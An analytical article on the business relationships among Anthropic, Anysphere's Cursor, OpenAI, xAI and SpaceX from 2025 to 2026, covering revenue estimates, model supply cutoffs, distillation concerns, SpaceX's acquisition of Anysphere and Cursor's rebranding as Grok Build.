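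Anthropic has published nothing comparable for Claude Code. Its prospectus and later amendments give no revenue for individual products, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch, so the February figure is still the latest official one. The $24 billion is an estimate by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures for Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex together. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so its estimate calls for some caution.

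Even so, Claude Code is almost certainly far ahead. It would be smaller than Cursor only if it made up less than a fifth of Menlo's total, and FutureSearch says developer surveys put it well ahead of Codex. Anthropic's overall growth also suggests a large lead. In February, Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026) reported that the company's annualized revenue was $14 billion, so Claude Code brought in about 18 percent of it. Sacra estimates that the total had reached $80 billion by the end of October. If Claude Code had kept the same share, its annualized revenue would be about $14 billion, roughly three times Cursor's figure for August and September.

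Adoption figures are harder to compare. Anysphere told Garfinkle that 67 percent of the Fortune 500 used Cursor, but a company can count as a user if one small team has it. Garfinkle also credits Claude Code with more than 300,000 business customers, but Anthropic (2025) gave that number in September 2025 for all its products, so it is weak evidence of Claude Code's adoption. Spending data from the corporate card company Ramp are more useful, and in early 2026 they showed Cursor's revenue still rising while the share of AI-buying businesses that paid for it fell slightly.

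That pattern could explain how Cursor lost customers and still grew. The consulting firm that paid Anysphere 25 percent more for the same usage increased Cursor's revenue without adding any developers. Growth from $3 billion or $4 billion in May to $4.6 billion by September is therefore weaker evidence of popularity than it looks, and it isn't evidence of profit. One of Anysphere's backers told Garfinkle in March that "burning $1 to make 90 cents isn't a business."

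Still, Cursor's revenue more than doubled in the seven months after people declared it dead. They were right that it had lost its lead and that developers were moving away from the kind of editor that had made it popular. Zach Lloyd, who runs the competitor Warp, told Garfinkle that he didn't believe the "Cursor is dead" memes but that "'The IDE is dead' is real." Anysphere's management seems to have agreed, since one of the company's internal values was "Delete the product."

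## Relying on a supplier that is also a competitor

Anthropic had three ways to hurt Anysphere. It could sell its own coding product, which it did in February 2025. It could make Claude more expensive for Cursor than for its own customers, and its flat monthly plans had roughly that effect. It could also stop selling Claude to Anysphere. Anysphere's only real protection was the large amount of money it paid Anthropic.

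Suppose Cursor's users bring Anthropic $100 million a month in API fees (an invented figure). If Anthropic cut Cursor off and $60 million of that work moved to Claude Code at the same prices, Anthropic would lose only $40 million a month and would hurt a competitor. The better Claude Code gets, the less a cutoff would cost Anthropic, and the less these fees protect Cursor. Good models from other suppliers have the opposite effect, because more users would stay with Cursor after a cutoff.

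Anysphere's employees often describe the relationship with Anthropic as "weird", according to *The Quiet, Galactic Ambitions of Cursor CEO Michael Truell*. One of them said both companies "kind of realized they needed each other".

### The "research effort" assurance

The most serious complaint about how Anthropic treated Anysphere comes from the same profile, which Business Insider published in June 2026. According to one unnamed person familiar with the discussions, Anthropic privately assured Anysphere before the launch that Claude Code was mostly a research effort. Anysphere declined to comment and Anthropic did not respond. The article doesn't date the conversation, name the executives, or quote them.

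If the report is accurate, Anthropic may have misled a customer or may have described the project fairly as it then stood. Decent evidence suggests the description was fair. Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026) reports that Claude Code started as a side project in an experimental division that Boris Cherny compares to Bell Labs. Anthropic labeled the public release a "research preview", and two months later Claude Code's revenue was still tiny compared with Cursor's.

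But Anthropic knew before the launch that its own engineers were choosing the tool without pressure, which strongly hinted that other companies' engineers might pay for it. The team was also building for a better model than the one it had. Calling Claude Code a "research effort" in early 2025 could be accurate and still leave out what Anysphere most needed to know, which was how good Anthropic expected the tool to become.

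Anthropic's reassurance was probably honest but incomplete. It would look much worse if Anthropic was still repeating it in the summer, after Claude Code's revenue had grown rapidly. An internal sales plan from before the launch would also change this judgment, but none is public.

It is also unclear how much harm the reassurance did. Anysphere might have started training its own models sooner if it had expected a serious competitor. It launched Composer in October 2025, eight months after Claude Code came out. But it could see Claude Code from February, and by July it was worried or impressed enough to hire the two people who ran it.

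### Windsurf, OpenAI and xAI

In June 2025, Anthropic ended most of its direct supply of Claude to Windsurf, a coding startup that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. Varun Mohan, Windsurf's chief executive, said the company had less than five days' notice. Windsurf could still get some Claude capacity through other providers, but not enough to replace what it had lost.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the decision at a TechCrunch event that week. He said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. Anthropic was also short of computing power and wanted to save it for long-term customers. He named Cursor as one of them.

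Later events support the first of these reasons. OpenAI's purchase fell through, Cognition bought Windsurf in July, and Anthropic agreed to supply Windsurf again. Cognition also makes a coding agent, so Anthropic must have objected mainly to OpenAI as the expected owner rather than to Windsurf's product.

In August 2025, Anthropic ended OpenAI's access to the Claude API. VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third party harnesses* cites Wired's sources as saying that OpenAI had been using Claude to benchmark its own models and test how they handled safety questions. Anthropic said this use violated its restrictions on competitors.

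In January 2026, Anthropic blocked the staff of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of Grok, from using Claude. They had been using it through Cursor for their own programming. TBPN Digest's *xAI staff were using Anthropic's Claude via Cursor* (2026) dates the block to the week of 12 January. JBizNews' *Musk’s xAI Launches Grok Build, Targeting Anthropic’s Claude in AI Coding Race* reports that Anthropic accused xAI's engineers of breaking its usage policies. VentureBeat describes the offense as using Claude for competitive research and calls Cursor a legitimate tool.

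The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* points out that AI labs commonly refuse to let other labs use their models, and finds it stranger that a leading lab had relied on a competitor's model for its daily work. Anysphere was in an uncomfortable position because Anthropic could decide which of Cursor's customers could use Claude. Although nobody accused Anysphere of breaking a rule, one of its customers could no longer use some of the models it sold.

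Anthropic's treatment of Windsurf had already made Anysphere's executives more afraid of depending on one supplier. Truell held an emergency "War Time" meeting a week before the xAI block. Afterward, executives compared Cursor's prices at length with those of Claude Code and Codex, and staff met Cursor's largest customers to reassure them.

Anthropic kept supplying Cursor throughout this period, although Anysphere also competed with it by selling a coding agent and, from October 2025, training coding models. Anthropic seems to have withheld its models only from companies that develop large general models to compete with Claude, and from products those companies were about to own. Anysphere fell into neither group because it was independent and Composer was a specialized model built on someone else's. It was also a far more valuable customer than xAI's engineers could have been.

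In 2026 Anysphere stopped being independent.

### SpaceX buys Anysphere

SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026. On 21 April it announced an agreement that let it either buy Anysphere for $60 billion later in the year or pay $10 billion for the companies' work together, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026). SpaceX's prospectus splits the $10 billion, which Anysphere would receive if the purchase didn't happen, into a $1.5 billion termination fee and $8.5 billion of free computing power.

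Truell had previously dismissed talk of selling the company, and the deal surprised many employees. Anysphere made the deal for SpaceX's computing power, since training a top model takes an enormous number of chips that Anysphere did not have. In his announcement on X, Truell called the partnership a way to "scale up Composer" and did not mention the possible sale.

SpaceX exercised the option on 16 June, a few days after its shares began trading. Nusca (2026) reported in *SpaceX will officially acquire Cursor for $60 billion* that the company would pay entirely in stock. The purchase closed on 14 August. Each Anysphere share became 9.7142 SpaceX shares, according to Ehsan, and Anysphere continued as a subsidiary. SpaceX also granted $23.4 billion in equity awards that depend on employees' future service, which gives people at Anysphere a strong reason to stay.

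The sale made Anysphere less dependent on Anthropic, because it now had the chips to train its own models and an owner that could afford to subsidize those models. But it also left Anysphere more exposed. The new owner developed Grok, so every company that sold models to Cursor was now supplying a direct competitor in models.

The suppliers' main worry was distillation, training one model on another model's answers. A developer who uses Claude or GPT in Cursor produces a long record of the model reading code, planning a change, making mistakes and fixing them, which is excellent material for training another coding model. Musk wrote on X that recent versions of Grok had improved significantly after training on "a lot" of Cursor data. Suppliers would want to know whether that data included their models' answers, though he may have meant only data that didn't, such as which of Composer's suggestions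 developers accepted.

### OpenAI's notice

Two weeks after the purchase closed, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, dated 28 August 2026, that it had told SpaceX it would end the contract that supplied Cursor. A change-of-control clause gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after someone bought Anysphere. OpenAI proposed a shutoff on 12 November, giving the maximum notice the contract allowed, 76 days. Cursor would keep access to existing models until then but would not get new ones, including Astra, which OpenAI was about to release.

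OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It said that Twitter, after Musk bought it, had broken its contract with OpenAI, and that Musk had admitted under oath earlier in 2026 that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms through distillation. OpenAI did not accuse Anysphere of anything and wrote that it had "enormous respect" for the team.

Musk replied that he "couldn't care less", according to Shah and Kalia's Reuters report, *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Truell said his company was talking to OpenAI to resolve the matter. He also said OpenAI's models handled only about 5 percent of Cursor's user traffic, though he had an obvious reason to make the loss sound small.

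OpenAI may have had less flattering reasons for its decision. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the decision would help Codex by removing a leading alternative for developers who wanted OpenAI's models. Musk had also just lost a lawsuit against OpenAI and was on terrible terms with Sam Altman, its chief executive. But IDC takes the distillation risk seriously too. It notes that developers could still connect Cursor to OpenAI with their own API keys, which would give OpenAI a direct contract with each developer and might make misuse easier to trace.

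OpenAI did not go through with the cutoff. On 12 November it extended Cursor's access without announcing a new end date. On 2 December it announced an agreement with SpaceX that keeps its models in the product (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). The whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, is now available there. OpenAI said the agreement strengthens protections on how SpaceX can use its models and their outputs, and credited "important technical progress" by both companies.

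*오픈AI, 8월 통보한 그록 빌드 차단 철회* (송, 2026) connects the agreement to better defenses against distillation. It reports that the success rate of attempts to extract the reasoning a model produces before it answers fell from 54.0 percent to 0.2 percent.

The reversal makes OpenAI's stated reason more believable. If it had mainly wanted to push developers toward Codex, it probably wouldn't have given Grok Build its best models three months later. OpenAI may have used the threat just to get a better contract, but even then the protections were among the things it wanted.

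### Why Anthropic stayed

A few hours after OpenAI's notice in August, Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, said that Anthropic planned to increase the computing power behind Claude in Cursor. The State of AI, a website about the industry, saw the irony: Anthropic had used this kind of cutoff first and now declined to repeat it. Its decisions look like this side by side:

| Date | Who was using Claude | Competing lab | What Anthropic did |
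|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Windsurf and its users | OpenAI, the expected buyer | cut most direct supply |
| August 2025 | OpenAI's staff | OpenAI | ended API access |
| January 2026 | xAI's staff, through Cursor | xAI | blocked them |
| August 2026 | Cursor's users | SpaceX, owner of Cursor and xAI | promised more computing power |

The first and last rows are hard to reconcile. If it was odd to sell Claude to OpenAI through Windsurf, it should also be odd to sell it to SpaceX, the maker of Grok, through Cursor. The case for a cutoff was stronger in 2026, because SpaceX had completed its purchase of Cursor, while OpenAI never completed its purchase of Windsurf.

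Anthropic now depended on SpaceX for computing capacity. In May 2026, four months after the xAI block, it agreed to rent a good part of SpaceX's capacity because it badly needed chips. Amodei told developers on 6 May that the company had planned for tenfold growth and got "something more like 80x", according to The Pragmatic Engineer.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July that SpaceX had trained Grok 4.5 on the same computing capacity it was leasing to Anthropic and Google. SpaceX said the model beat some of Anthropic's models on speed, price and performance, and made it available on every Cursor plan. SpaceX was therefore both a supplier and a competitor to Anthropic, and was about to become a large customer as well. Some of the extra computing power that Brown promised for Cursor may come from SpaceX.

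The analyst firm IDC considers the lease a plausible reason for Anthropic to keep supplying Cursor, and contrasts Cursor with Windsurf. Anthropic has not said that the lease influenced it, and no public document makes one agreement depend on the other. The lease also can't explain why Anthropic supplied Cursor for the first two years, when it had no such deal with SpaceX.

Anthropic would have had ordinary commercial reasons to make Brown's promise even without the lease. Cursor was probably still one of its largest customers, and OpenAI's departure would have left more of Cursor's users looking for another top model. The promise was well timed to win them.

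But Anthropic had to accept a real risk of distillation to keep that revenue. The lease probably mattered here, because cutting off Cursor would have annoyed a supplier that Anthropic could not easily replace. A shortage of computing power was one of Anthropic's reasons for dropping Windsurf in June 2025, and a year later it gave Anthropic a reason to stay on good terms with Cursor's owner.

OpenAI returned only after negotiating stronger protections. Anthropic may have similar protections, or it may have accepted more risk. The terms of its contract are not public, including whether Anthropic can cancel after a change of owner.

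### What Truell says about Anthropic

Truell has praised how Anthropic treats its customers. In the interview about Claude that Anthropic published, he says the company has been committed from the start to being "a platform that folks can build lasting businesses on top of". He attributes this to its principles, which he says are well known on safety but also extend to how it serves customers.

An interview meant to promote Claude would not have included a complaint, and Truell had good reason to be polite to a supplier he could not easily do without. But in January 2026 he held an emergency meeting about replacing it, which suggests that in private he was less relaxed about depending on it.

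Still, Anthropic never cut Cursor off. It kept selling Claude to Anysphere after Claude Code succeeded, after Composer, and after the sale to SpaceX. For a startup choosing a supplier, this record is more useful than what Truell says in the interview, though the record also includes Windsurf's experience. Anthropic has supplied a competitor dependably as long as it also had strong reasons to keep that competitor's business.

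### Claude in Grok Build

When SpaceX bought Anysphere, it already had a coding agent called Grok Build, a terminal program that xAI had launched in May 2026 to compete with Claude Code. On 30 November SpaceX gave Cursor, including its desktop app, the same name. The terminal program now runs on the agent software that Anysphere built for Cursor. It also supports models from Anthropic, Google and several developers of open-weight models, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026).

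Truell, now a senior vice president in SpaceX's AI division, said the company was "continuing to double down" on letting users choose their model. Ehsan notes that the new name could still put off developers who liked Cursor partly because it seemed neutral. They have some reason to worry, because SpaceX keeps more of the money when a customer uses Grok, and it can make Grok cheaper. When Grok 4.5 came out in July, it cost $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $25 for Claude Opus 4.8. SpaceX could also reduce the use of Claude without removing it, by changing the default model or adjusting the limits on each plan.

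SpaceX is also trying to win over Claude Code's users. 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026) reports that the terminal program can import their settings and continue their earlier sessions. It can also continue sessions from Codex. A developer can therefore start a task in Claude Code and finish it in Grok Build, still using Claude. Anthropic would lose some use of Claude Code but still get paid for the model.
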